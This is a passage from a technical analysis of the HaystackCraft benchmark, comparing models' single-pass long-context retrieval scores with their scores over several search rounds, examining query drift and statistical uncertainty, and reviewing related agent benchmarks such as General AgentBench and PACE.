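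A tester who shuffles the articles would therefore underestimate how well Gemma does in a real search system, where the best results come first. Li and colleagues recommend using the order a working system would use. Order also matters in the multi-round test, because a model that writes a worse query gets the articles in a worse order in the next round.

### How the rounds work

For the multi-round half, the researchers picked 100 of the 500 questions at random. A run with *T* rounds goes like this:

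1. Take the original question as the current question, and start an empty list of analyses.
2. Rank the Wikipedia articles for the current question and build a haystack of the chosen size.
3. Give the model its past analyses, the haystack and the current question. Ask it to summarise what it has found and refine the question.
4. Add the summary to the list and make the refined question the current one. Go back to step 2 until the model has written *T* − 1 summaries.
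5. Build a final haystack for the current question and ask the model to answer it.

With one round, the procedure skips steps 3 and 4 and is the same as the static test. With two rounds, the model writes one summary before answering, and with three, it writes two.

Summaries carry over from one round to the next, but articles do not unless the new search returns them again. This resembles a harness that clears old tool results and keeps the agent's notes. The prompt tells the model that it may copy the original question forward unchanged. If the model rewrites the question, the final round uses the rewritten version, but the scorer still compares the model's answer with the correct answer to the original question.

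In the enforced setting, the model must complete two or three rounds even if it finds the answer in the first. In the variable setting, it can answer as soon as it is confident, or write a summary and a new question and continue, up to three rounds in total.

The researchers ran every test with two search methods. They chose BM25 with links because it produces milder distractors, and dense search without links because it produces harsher ones.

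### Scores after one, two and three rounds

These are the F1 scores with BM25 and links, at 128,000 tokens per round. The last column gives round retention after three rounds.

| Model | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Free to stop | Round retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.5 | 51.8 | 40.7 | 65.5 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.7 | 60.9 | 54.8 | 62.0 | 0.79 |
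| Qwen3-8B | 68.7 | 54.6 | 46.2 | 59.8 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65.4 | 61.8 | 57.0 | 65.0 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 48.1 | 36.8 | 21.9 | 35.0 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.5 | 36.3 | 29.3 | 40.9 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 | 27.9 | 32.8 | 29.7 | 0.82 |

In all 96 comparisons, covering every model, length and search method, scores were lower after three enforced rounds than after one. Scores usually fell further in the third round, though in a few cases they recovered a little of what they had lost in the second.

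Llama-3.1-8B's apparent recovery in the third round is probably not real. Its two-round scores at the four longest lengths are identical to two decimal places under both search methods, so at least one set looks like a copying error.

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is the clearest evidence that static scores can mislead. It grows from 2.6 points after one round to 22.6 after three. GPT-5 mini falls from second place to fifth, behind Qwen3-8B, a small open model it had beaten after one round.

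At shorter lengths, a buyer relying on the static scores would have chosen the wrong model for multi-round tasks. With BM25 and links, GPT-5 mini scored higher than GPT-5 in a single round at every length up to 64,000 tokens, where it led 75.3 to 73.0. After three rounds at that length, GPT-5 mini scored 36.4 and GPT-5 scored 64.1. One cause is query drift. GPT-5 mini sometimes rewrote an open question as a yes-or-no question and then answered "Yes".

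The two Gemini models also swap ranks, with Pro leading Flash-Lite by 4.3 points in a single pass and trailing it by 2.3 points after three rounds. This would surprise most buyers, since Flash-Lite is cheaper and less capable.

### The second search method

With dense search, the two GPT-5 models start even closer together and end further apart. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 falls from 71.7 after one round to 65.5 after three, and GPT-5 mini falls from 70.1 to 37.9. GPT-5 mini drops from second to fifth here too, so its decline is not specific to one retriever.

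Other models' losses depend more on the search method. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 8.4 points over three rounds with BM25 and links, but almost nothing with dense search (63.3 to 63.2). Gemma-3-12B kept 64% of its score with BM25 and links and 50% with dense search. The share of its score that a model kept across rounds in this experiment therefore depends on both the model and the retriever, and a buyer with a different search system might see quite different losses.

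### When the model may stop

Letting the models choose when to stop recovered much of the drop in their scores. GPT-5 mini scored 65.5 with BM25 and links, compared with 40.7 when it had to complete three rounds. GPT-5 scored 72.0, so the gap between the two shrank from 22.6 points to 6.5. At this length, all the models except Llama-3.1-8B scored higher when they could choose when to stop than when they had to complete three rounds.

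But a model that can stop after any round should ideally do at least as well as in a single pass, because it could answer the easy questions at once and use the extra rounds only for the others. In practice, free stopping beat the single pass in only 2 of 48 comparisons across models and lengths with BM25 and links, and in 9 of 48 with dense search. Five of those nine were for Gemma-3-12B, which gained at every length from 8,000 tokens up with dense search but showed no such pattern with BM25 and links.

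GPT-5 came closest to benefiting from the choice of when to stop. With dense search at 128,000 tokens, it scored 73.0 when it could stop freely and 71.7 in a single pass, but at 32,000 tokens it scored 71.2 when it could stop freely and 77.0 in a single pass. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the models reliably gave better answers when allowed extra rounds, and that the models are poor at judging when to stop.

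### Longer inputs or more rounds

Li and colleagues conclude from the multi-round results that a static score does not reliably predict how robust a model will be over several rounds, and they give the GPT-5 pair as their example. They also conclude that models tolerate longer inputs better than additional rounds. They advise people who build agents to give a model more text at once ("width") before giving it more rounds ("depth").

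GPT-5 mini illustrates the second conclusion especially well. It scored 72.5 with BM25 and links in one pass over 128,000 tokens. In three rounds of 8,000 tokens each, it scored 41.0, even though it had at most 24,000 tokens of articles to read in total. Its three-round scores were about the same at 8,000 tokens as at 128,000.

To check how general this is, we can start each model at one round and 8,000 tokens, then raise only the length or only the number of rounds. With BM25 and links, GPT-5 lost 2.2 points when the length rose to 128,000 tokens and 7.2 when the number of rounds rose to three. Across the eight models and two search methods, adding rounds lowered scores more than adding length in 12 of 16 cases. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with both methods, Gemini 2.5 Pro with BM25 and links, and, narrowly, Llama-3.1-8B with dense search. So the advice suits most of these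 models, but Flash-Lite users had more reason to worry about length.

The comparison also depends on the ranges tested. A sixteenfold increase in text and a threefold increase in rounds aren't equivalent, and testing longer texts or more rounds could change which one lowers a model's score more. Still, the results show that a model that copes with 128,000 tokens won't necessarily cope easily with three short rounds.

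### Newer models and related tests

The newest models in HaystackCraft date from 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. A rerun would be fairly simple, because Li and colleagues have released the code under an open licence, with separate programs for the static, enforced and variable settings. Testers can choose the model, retriever, input length and number of rounds. Until someone does this, the figures for GPT-5 mini are evidence that a large gap can occur, but we don't know how large it is in current models.

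The effect of extra rounds looks less uniform in related work. *TRIO* (2026) describes a question-answering system that searches in rounds, with a "judge agent" that decides when to stop. When the researchers fixed the number of rounds at between one and five, F1 on MuSiQue rose slightly at first and then fell. On Bamboogle, another set of multi-hop questions, F1 jumped at three rounds and rose only a little after that. The system did best on both sets when the judge could stop it at any point up to three rounds.

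These results are more favourable to repeated searching than HaystackCraft's, plausibly because a second query in an ordinary search system can find an article that the first one missed. In HaystackCraft, every needle is already in the first haystack, so a second round can add much less and has just as many chances to go wrong. *TRIO* also has a dedicated component that decides when to stop, while HaystackCraft leaves this to the model answering the question.

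GPT-5 mini does not collapse in every multi-round task, either. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives models arithmetic problems with missing facts and compares their performance when they request the facts in a single turn with their performance when they must obtain them through a conversation. Several models that did well in the single turn became less reliable in conversation, and two Qwen3 models did much worse on the harder problems. GPT-5 mini stayed stable on both the easy and the hard problems.

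## Separating the effects of noise, repetition and test design

GPT-5 mini's steep decline over three rounds in HaystackCraft could come from the distractors, the extra rounds, or the rules of the test. Li and colleagues also ran every model with only the needles, in one round and in three, which helps separate these causes.

### Noise alone, rounds alone, and both

With BM25 and links, GPT-5 mini scores 79.9 in one round on the needles alone. Adding distractors up to 128,000 tokens lowers the score by 7.4 points, to 72.5. Adding two more rounds without distractors lowers it by 39.1 points, to 40.8. Adding both lowers it to 40.7, about the same loss as the extra rounds alone. Li and colleagues publish these scores but do not make this comparison, so the losses in the table were calculated for this report.

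| Model | One round, needles alone | Lost to noise | Lost to rounds | Lost to both | Both, minus the sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 7.4 | 39.1 | 39.1 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 15.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 21.1 | +8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.6 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 17.6 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 3.3 | 22.1 | 25.8 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.5 | 21.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 | −11.2 |
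| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 60.6 | 12.5 | 36.6 | 38.7 | −10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 16.9 | 30.4 | 24.1 | −23.2 |

GPT-5 mini collapses just as much without noise, so noise cannot explain the collapse. Every model except Flash-Lite loses more performance from the multiple rounds than from the noise.

If the effects of noise and rounds added up, the last column would be close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro loses about 6 points to noise alone and 7 to multiple rounds alone, but 21 to both, which is 8 more than the sum. A plausible explanation for this interaction is that the model writes a slightly wrong note when the haystack is noisy, then builds on that note in the next round.

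The large negative numbers lower down arise because a weak model has fewer points to lose. Subtracting both of Gemma's losses from its starting score would leave 18.0, well below the 29.3 it actually gets. But noise leaves Gemma with 68% of its score and rounds leave it with 59%, and applying both percentages gives 26.7, much closer to the actual score. So whether Gemma shows an interaction depends on whether we measure losses in points or percentages. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows an interaction either way, since applying its percentages predicts 63.4 and it gets 54.8.

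The noise column, like HaystackCraft's static scores, mixes the effects of length and distraction. A tester could separate them by adding a third condition with the same needles and neutral filler of the same length. The tester could also vary the share of distractors while keeping the length fixed. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) notes that nobody had studied how that share affects performance on long inputs, and describes the effect as nonlinear. If so, testing a single mixture of filler and distractors would not be enough to measure it.

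### What 100 questions can show

Each multi-round score is an average over 100 questions. If every answer were marked either right or wrong, the standard error would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), or 4.3 points for a score of 75 and 4.9 for a score of 40. Partial credit makes the error somewhat smaller.

The tables also include single-pass scores on all 500 questions for five of the models. At 128,000 tokens with BM25 and links, Qwen3-8B scored 62.4 on the full set and 68.7 on the 100 questions in the multi-round half. The other four models' scores on the two sets differed by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

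The runs on the needles alone have no distractors to choose, so the search method can affect only the order of the needles. The tables for the two search methods therefore give two sets of results for nearly the same experiment, and comparing them is another check on noise. Of the 16 pairs of scores for two and three rounds, half differ by less than 2 points, but four differ by more than 5. The largest gap is for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 26.5 after three rounds in one table and 36.7 in the other. Its row is the least trustworthy, because its two-round scores from 16,000 tokens up also look like a copying error.

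The gap between the two GPT-5 models is too large to be chance. After three rounds at 128,000 tokens, it is 22.6 points overall (standard error at most 6.9) and 30.9 points on the needles alone (standard error at most 6.7). The standard errors are calculated as if the two models' errors were independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are probably smaller.

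Gemini 2.5 Pro's interaction is much less certain. It combines four scores, each with its own error, so its standard error could be as high as 9.3 points, more than the 8.1-point effect itself. With dense search, GPT-5's interaction goes from +5.3 to −0.9 and Flash-Lite's from +5.2 to about −5, as you would expect if both were mostly chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reappears at +8.5. It also grows with input length under both search methods, starting at 8,000 tokens from −4.4 with BM25 and links and from +0.9 with dense search. This makes it the best candidate for a real interaction, but all these figures come from the same 100 questions, so they don't confirm it independently.

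Running the multi-round half on all 500 questions would cut the standard errors by more than half, and running each question several times would also help. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 750 multi-hop questions, 450 of them from MuSiQue, five times each. A simulated user reveals each question one clue at a time, a retriever searches at every turn, and the model under test may try to answer as it goes. They put intervals around the differences with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two conditions. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Because both conditions always use the same questions, a batch of hard ones doesn't distort the comparison.

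When the question arrived in pieces, the 90th-percentile score across a question's five runs fell by only 1.9 points, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened from 13.4 points to 19.7. The models could still do the task, but less consistently. HaystackCraft's multi-round tables give only one figure per setting, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 mini fails the same questions every time or different ones.

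### GPT-5 mini with nothing in the way

When the harness supplies only the needles, a bad query can't bring in bad articles. The input is also short, so only the model's own notes and rewritten question can mislead it.

GPT-5 mini's score falls from 79.9 to 56.5 in the second round and to 40.8 in the third. It loses slightly under 30% of its remaining score in each extra round, roughly what we would see if every rewrite had a fixed chance of spoiling the question. GPT-5 loses 5.6 points in the second round and only 1.0 in the third.

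When GPT-5 mini can stop early, it scores 73.5 on the needles alone. The model can therefore usually answer if it is allowed to, but this result doesn't show whether the notes or the rewritten questions hurt performance, since a model that answers in the first round avoids both.

### Five failed runs

Li and colleagues print five failed runs, which suggest what goes wrong.

One is a factual error. Asked "What body of water is by the place John Dury died?", Gemma-3-12B writes in its first note that Dury died in Edinburgh, which was actually his birthplace. Its next question is about the water near Edinburgh, "where John Dury died". In the second round it repeats the claim and attributes it to the article on Dury. Its final answer is the Firth of Forth. The article was in the haystack every time, so the model could have corrected the mistake.

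Three of the runs are cases of query drift:

- GPT-5 has to say in what year the Brazilian republic was formed. In its first rewrite it also asks for the date, and in its second it writes the answer into the question. It finally answers "15 November 1889", while the answer key has only "1889".
- GPT-5 mini has to name the country of citizenship of a member of the band that performed *Visions of Eden*. It identifies the musician, David DeFeis, and by the second rewrite it is asking "Is David DeFeis a citizen of the United States?" It answers "Yes".
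- GPT-5 mini has to say when the country that contains Mintu was unified. It turns this into a choice between (A) Sarawak joining Malaysia in 1963 and (B) the independence of Malaya in 1957. It answers "A".

In all three, the model seems to have had the information it needed, or a good guess at it. GPT-5 had already found the year, and GPT-5 mini's second question about DeFeis reads like a request to confirm an answer. The enforced setting encourages such questions because a model that finds the answer in the first round must still write a question for the next one. Unless it copies the original question, it can ask for little except confirmation or detail.

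In the last run, Gemini 2.5 Pro has to give the nickname of the state that John Kerry's running mate represented in the Senate. It works out that the state is North Carolina but misses the text about the "Old North State". The question doesn't drift, because the model copies the original forward both times, but its notes drift slightly. In them it writes that the articles never give an *official* nickname, although the question didn't ask for an official one, and it ends up refusing to name any. The same failure could easily occur in a single pass, which a tester could check by looking at the model's one-round answer to the question.

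The three kinds of failure need different remedies, but five examples can't show how common each one is. Li and colleagues chose the examples as representative and gave no counts. To get counts, a tester would take a random sample of the runs where a model was right after one round and wrong after three, and have people label the first mistake in each.

### A question with two jobs

In HaystackCraft, the retriever uses the rewritten question to rank articles, and the model has to answer that same question, even in the final round. That is why GPT-5 mini could answer "A". The final prompt includes the model's notes, but it includes the original question only if the model copied it forward or happened to mention it.

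*HANRAG* (2025) says that methods which reuse the user's original query for every search often struggle to find the information they need for questions with three or more hops. An agent can write a new query for each search without losing the original question. A prompt in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) gives a managing agent the original question, the latest intermediate answer and the step number. If the question is who supervises John's boss, and the latest answer is that the boss is Mary, the agent should write "Who is Mary's supervisor?" At the next step, it sees the original question again.

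The obvious control is to show the model the original question in the final round, which need not take much computation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested whether restating everything the user has said helps. The researchers added one turn with the restatement to the end of logs of finished conversations. Everything before that turn was the same in both versions, so they could compare the results directly.

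A tester could do the same with HaystackCraft by keeping the notes from the first two rounds and rerunning only the last. On the needles alone, there are four combinations of question and notes:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Original question** | 79.9 (one round) | not published |
| **Rewritten question** | not published | 40.8 (three rounds) |

The table shows GPT-5 mini's scores. If it scored close to 80 with its notes and the original question, query drift would explain nearly all of its loss. If it stayed close to 40, the notes would be the cause. The failed runs suggest query drift, but that is only a guess until someone measures the scores missing from the table.

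Handa and Azad's results also suggest that restating the question helps. When they ended each conversation by repeating all the clues, the systems that first use a language model to extract names or keywords from the query recovered their full single-turn performance, and the others recovered part of it. But the retriever also received the repeated clues, so better searches may account for some of the gain.

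Adding old text to a search query can also make retrieval worse. In the same experiments, six of the seven retrieval methods did better when they searched with everything the user had said so far, but BM25 did better with only the latest message. A cleaner control for HaystackCraft would therefore add the original question to the model's prompt and leave the model's search query unchanged.

### Evidence that never goes missing

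HaystackCraft puts the needles for the original question in every haystack, however far the model's new question strays from it. In this respect, it is easier than an ordinary search system. With an ordinary system, Gemma's search for water near Edinburgh might not have returned an article on the place where Dury really died.

Because the test guarantees that no needed article is missing, extra rounds can't find one. The test therefore measures how much unnecessary rounds hurt performance. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether an agent should search more than once.

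*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result under different rules. The study tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. In one condition, the models received exactly the passages needed to answer, much like HaystackCraft's needles alone. In another, they searched for the evidence in up to five steps and could stop early. At each step, the model received the original question along with its previous queries and partial answers. All 11 models did better when they had to search. GPT-5 rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73.9% to 84.4%. In HaystackCraft, the same two models lost about 7 points each over three rounds on the needles alone.

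Part of the gain came from extra reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the evidence at once and told it to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%. Searching in steps scored only 3.9 points higher than that. For two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the remaining advantage was about 3 points. The researchers did not run this control on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefit of the rounds themselves therefore looks modest, even in the best conditions. Searching in steps also made some models miss questions they could otherwise answer. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching in steps, but it gained just 2.7 points overall because it missed many others that it could answer from the supplied passages.

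The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to any single rule. Letting the model stop early is probably not enough to produce it, since GPT-5 still lost 1.8 points on HaystackCraft's needles alone when it could do so. Keeping the original question in view may matter more, but the subject, the scoring, or the extra passages returned by search may also matter more.

To settle this for HaystackCraft, a tester would rerun it without guaranteed needles and record which needles each search returns. The tester could then distinguish wrong answers that follow a failed search from wrong answers given with all the evidence at hand. Handa and Azad kept such records. In cases where the single-turn and multi-turn versions had both retrieved every supporting passage, the multi-turn version still scored 11.6 points lower, so a failure to find the evidence does not explain that gap.

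### Half marks for a correct date

GPT-5's answer about Brazil, "15 November 1889", is correct by any ordinary standard but scores only 50 out of 100 on F1. One of its three words is in the answer key, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1.

Small penalties like this could explain GPT-5's loss of 6.6 points over three rounds on the needles alone, since 13 half-marked answers in 100 would account for all of it. They can't plausibly explain GPT-5 mini's loss of 39.1 points, which would take 78 half-marked answers in 100, or nearly every question it had got right in one round.

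The usual control is to have a language model judge whether each answer is correct. Handa and Azad did this for three of their ten models and still found a clear drop, so F1 did not cause the drop in their experiments. Li and colleagues could do the same with their saved answers, without rerunning the agents. A judge would presumably accept the date in the Brazil case. It would still be right to reject "Yes" and "A", because neither gives the country or year the question asked for.

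Asking for a provisional answer after every round would also help. In the enforced setting, HaystackCraft counts only the last answer, so a model that had the right answer in round one and later changed it gets the same score as a model that never had it. Asking might change how the model behaves, so the tester should run the version with provisional answers as a separate condition.

### What working agents pass on

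Li and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their design. Their prompt tells the model that it may copy the original question, so a model that turns it into a multiple-choice question has made an avoidable mistake. GPT-5 worked under the same rules as GPT-5 mini and lost far less. The rules can account for the test's heavy penalty on rewriting, but not for how much worse GPT-5 mini rewrites than GPT-5.

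Working agents also rewrite their instructions. After compaction, an agent may have only its own summary of what the user wanted. The AI chip maker Cerebras publishes a recipe for a search agent that works from a "research brief", which includes the user's answers to clarifying questions. The agent uses this brief to write its searches and again to summarise each article. A mistake in the brief could affect every later step, much as a bad rewrite does in HaystackCraft. But the user helps to write the brief, whereas nobody checks GPT-5 mini's questions between rounds.

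GPT-5 mini's 39-point loss is therefore much more relevant to a buyer whose harness has one agent rewrite the user's request and pass it to another that never sees the original. The loss probably overstates the risk if the harness keeps the request word for word in every prompt.

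## Checking whether static scores rank agents correctly

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini have nearly the same static score but very different scores after three rounds. This one pair can't show that static scores are a bad guide in general, because a test could rank 27 pairs of models correctly and still get the 28th badly wrong. To judge how well static scores predict multi-round scores, we need to compare the rankings they give across a whole group of models.

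### How to test a prediction

The tester runs the same models on the static retrieval test and the multi-round agent test, then compares the results. Rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. The share of model pairs that rank in the same order on both tests is easier to interpret, because it is the chance that the model with the better static score is also the better agent, compared with 50% for guessing.

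These comparisons usually involve between five and fifteen models, which is very few. A common approximation for the 95% range of a rank correlation *ρ* among *n* models is

artanh(*ρ*) ± 1.96 × √(1.06/(*n* − 3)),

with both ends then converted back by taking tanh. For a correlation of 0.69 among eight models, the range is −0.05 to 0.94, so the true agreement could be anything from none to nearly perfect. With 40 models, the range would be 0.47 to 0.83.

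A correlation also depends on which models are in the group. If some are very weak, almost any test will rank them last, and the correlation will look high even if the test can't tell the rest apart. Buyers rarely choose between a leading model and a small one from 2024, so the correlation among the models they are seriously considering is more useful to them.

Anyone who builds a formula to predict agent scores also needs to test it on models they didn't use to build it. A formula with many adjustable weights can fit the original models almost perfectly and still fail on a new one.

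### Eight models in HaystackCraft

Li and colleagues base their warning about static scores on the GPT-5 pair and publish no correlations, so we calculated the figures in this table from their scores. The static score is the one-round F1 at 128,000 tokens. The five best models are those that score above 65 in one round with BM25 and links.

| One-round score compared with | Models | BM25 with links | Dense |
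|---|---|---|---|
| Score after three enforced rounds | All eight | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Score after three enforced rounds | Five best | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score when free to stop | All eight | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Score when free to stop | Five best | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With BM25 and links, the correlation between static and three-round scores falls from 0.69 to 0.10 when we leave out the three weakest models. The higher figure mostly reflects the gap between those three and the other five. Of the 28 pairs of models, 20 keep their order after three rounds, including all 15 that compare one of the five best with one of the three weakest. Among the five best, only 5 of 10 pairs keep their order, which is no better than guessing, and the three weakest end up in reverse order.

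Statisticians call this effect restricted range. When a group's static scores lie close together, small differences in other abilities are enough to change the order. The effect has a standard formula for Pearson's correlation, which works like rank correlation but uses the scores themselves. If the correlation in the full group is *r*, and the scores in the smaller group are *u* times as spread out, the expected correlation in the smaller group is

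*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

In HaystackCraft, *r* is 0.81 for all eight models and *u* is 0.27, so we would expect a correlation of 0.35 among the five best, but it is actually 0.09. GPT-5 mini accounts for the difference. The correlation among the other four is 0.52, although with so few models a single exception can change the result this much.

The one-round score on the needles alone predicts the three-round ranking almost as well as the score at 128,000 tokens. Its rank correlation with the three-round scores is 0.67 under both search methods, while the correlations for the 128,000-token score are 0.69 and 0.76. The static score therefore seems to predict the ranking mostly because it reflects how well a model answers multi-hop questions in general. Adding more than 100,000 tokens of distractors makes the test much harder but improves the prediction only a little, if at all.

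Static scores rank models far more accurately when the models can choose when to stop. Some of this agreement comes from the setup, because a model that answers in the first round has more or less taken the static test. But many agents in practical use can also stop when they are ready, and for them the static ranking may be a reasonable guide.

### Tolerance of noise and tolerance of rounds

The correlations above are between scores. The share of its score a model loses to distractors is a much weaker predictor of the share it loses over multiple rounds. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between noise retention and round retention is 0.29 with BM25 and links, and 0.12 with dense search. For example, with BM25 and links, GPT-5 mini keeps 91% of its score when distractors are added but only 56% of the remaining score over three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranks fifth on noise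 retention and first on round retention.

These two figures are probably a little too low, because a chance error in the one-round score with distractors raises one ratio and lowers the other. With 100 questions per score, the bias could be up to about 0.2.

We can reduce this bias by taking the two ratios from separate runs. HaystackCraft has separate one-round runs for its two search methods, so we can compare noise retention under one method with round retention under the other. This gives 0.33 and 0.21, slightly higher than before but still weak. Some bias remains because all the runs use the same 100 questions.

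The link could be stronger than 0.29, since with only eight models the 95% range runs from −0.54 to 0.83. But these results don't support the idea that a model that handles distractors well will also hold up over extra rounds.

### Ten models with a large set of tools

General AgentBench, by a different team (Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University), tests ten models on long search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The models do the tasks under two conditions. In the first, the model has only the tools for the type of task it is doing. In the second, called the general setting, it has the tools for every type of task. The researchers also ran the ten models on MRCR, LongBench v2 and HELMET.

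They report that static scores correlate only weakly with agent scores, except for a moderate correlation between MRCR and the reasoning tasks. They conclude that long-context ability on static tests transfers poorly to agent tasks.

However, their method has a serious flaw because it ignores which model in each pair scored higher. They calculated Pearson's correlation between the absolute differences in static scores and the absolute differences in agent scores for each pair of models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.0 on MRCR and averages 32.4 as an agent in the general setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 35.5 and 45.0. This pair enters the calculation as differences of 44.5 and 12.6, just as it would if Gemini had scored higher on both by the same margins.

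In an extreme case, three models might score 1, 2 and 3 on one test and 3, 2 and 1 on another. The tests rank the models in opposite orders, but the absolute difference between each pair of models is the same on both tests, so the differences have a correlation of 1. The published figures therefore show whether models far apart on one test are also far apart on the other, which is of little use for choosing a model.

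Rank correlations show whether a relationship is positive or negative. The ones below were again calculated for this reference from the published scores, with tied models given their average rank.

| Static test | Agent average, relevant tools only | Agent average, all tools |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| LongBench v2 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| HELMET | 0.76 | 0.68 |

In the general setting, MRCR scores are almost no help in predicting how the agents rank, and LongBench v2 scores help a little. HELMET, the test with the widest mix of tasks, predicts the ranking much better than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

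The reported moderate correlation between MRCR and reasoning doesn't hold up when models are compared by rank. The paper's method gives about 0.39 on the published scores, but the rank correlation is −0.19. GPT-5 comes second on MRCR and first on reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on MRCR and last on reasoning. Both models score far from most others on both tests, and because the method uses absolute differences between scores, it treats both cases as agreement.

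### Extra tools can change the answer

The same models did the same tasks in both columns of the table, so the drop in MRCR's correlation from 0.53 to 0.09 has to come from the extra tools or from chance. Results on the reasoning tasks suggest that the tools matter a lot. These tasks are 75 questions from MathHay, a benchmark of calculation problems based on long collections of documents, with no tools of its own. MRCR's rank correlation with the models' scores on these questions is 0.70 when the models are given only MathHay's material, and −0.19 when they are also given the tools from all the other benchmarks.

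The two Gemini models cause much of this reversal. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 61.3% to 24.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 60.0% to 36.0%, while GPT-5 stays at 64.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a very good MRCR score, but its performance still drops when it is given tools it doesn't need.

The extra length may not be the main problem. When the researchers cut the tool descriptions from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the tool-use tasks barely changed, from 34.8% to 35.5%. But on a web-browsing benchmark, about half of its tool calls went to tools meant for other kinds of task. MRCR can't detect that sort of mistake because it doesn't involve choosing tools.

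### How much of this could be chance

The agent averages are less precise than they appear in the table. The reported standard error for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, is 2 to 5 points, which looks too small. GPT-5 solved 36% of 50 tasks there, and the usual formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives that result a standard error of 6.8 points.

Averaging over all four types of task reduces the error to about 2 points. But five of the ten models have averages between 29.7 and 32.6 in the general setting, so their order is largely due to chance. Across every possible ordering of those five, MRCR's correlation ranges from −0.05 to 0.43 and HELMET's from 0.43 to 0.87. HELMET's lead therefore doesn't depend on how the five are ordered.

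This result may still depend on which models are included. Without the two Gemini models, MRCR's correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.36. The 95% intervals for ten models are also wide, from −0.59 to 0.69 for MRCR and from 0.07 to 0.92 for HELMET.

### Predicting agent scores from 100 short items

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion about static tests. They use a model's answers to 100 static items to predict how well it will do on four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds bugs whose reports include images; SWT-Bench, where models write tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, where they answer questions that require web browsing and other tools.

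Static testing is attractive because it is cheaper. By their estimates, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while running 100 static items costs at most about $12.

The items come from a pool of 44,238 questions in 19 benchmarks, covering subjects such as planning, mathematics, coding and visual puzzles. For each agent benchmark, PACE selects items in two ways:

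1. It measures how closely each item's results follow the agent scores across the models, using the absolute value of the rank correlation, and takes the items with the highest values. An item that good agents tend to fail is as useful as one that they tend to pass.
2. It multiplies that value by the item's leverage and takes the highest products. To get the leverage, PACE uses singular value decomposition, which reduces the full table of models and items to a few underlying patterns. An item has high leverage if it contributes a lot to those patterns.

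The two lists add up to 100 different items. PACE then fits a linear regression for each list, which assigns weights so that the weighted results come as close as possible to the known agent scores. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two:

*ŷ* = *λŷ*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*ŷ*₂.

The agent scores used for fitting contain chance errors too, because each benchmark has only a few hundred tasks. Song and colleagues therefore redraw the tasks at random many times and fit the weights to all the resulting scores together. Without this step, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores drops from 0.81 to 0.66.

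### Holding one model out

Chance correlations are a serious danger with 44,238 items and only 14 models. Even if none of the items had anything to do with agent work, more than 300 would have a rank correlation beyond ±0.7 with the agent scores of 13 models, and a careless selection could consist entirely of such items.

Song and colleagues guard against this by leaving out one model at a time. They choose the items and fit the weights using the other 13, predict the score of the one they left out, and repeat this for all 14 models.

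A comparison with lasso, a standard method that chooses items and weights in one step, shows why the check is necessary. Lasso's average error rises from 0.5 points on models it has already seen to 5.7 points on the models left out, and its rank correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.46. PACE has a larger error than lasso on the models already seen (2.9 points) but a smaller one on the models left out (3.8 points).

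| Agent benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error and the lowest rank correlation. We would expect this if the models' scores on it are close together, since a two-point error is then enough to swap adjacent models in the ranking. A buyer should therefore look at the last two columns before the first.

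PACE needs few items. With 25, its average error is 4.0 points and its rank correlation is 0.83, compared with 3.3 points and 0.87 with 400.

### Few of the chosen items have long inputs

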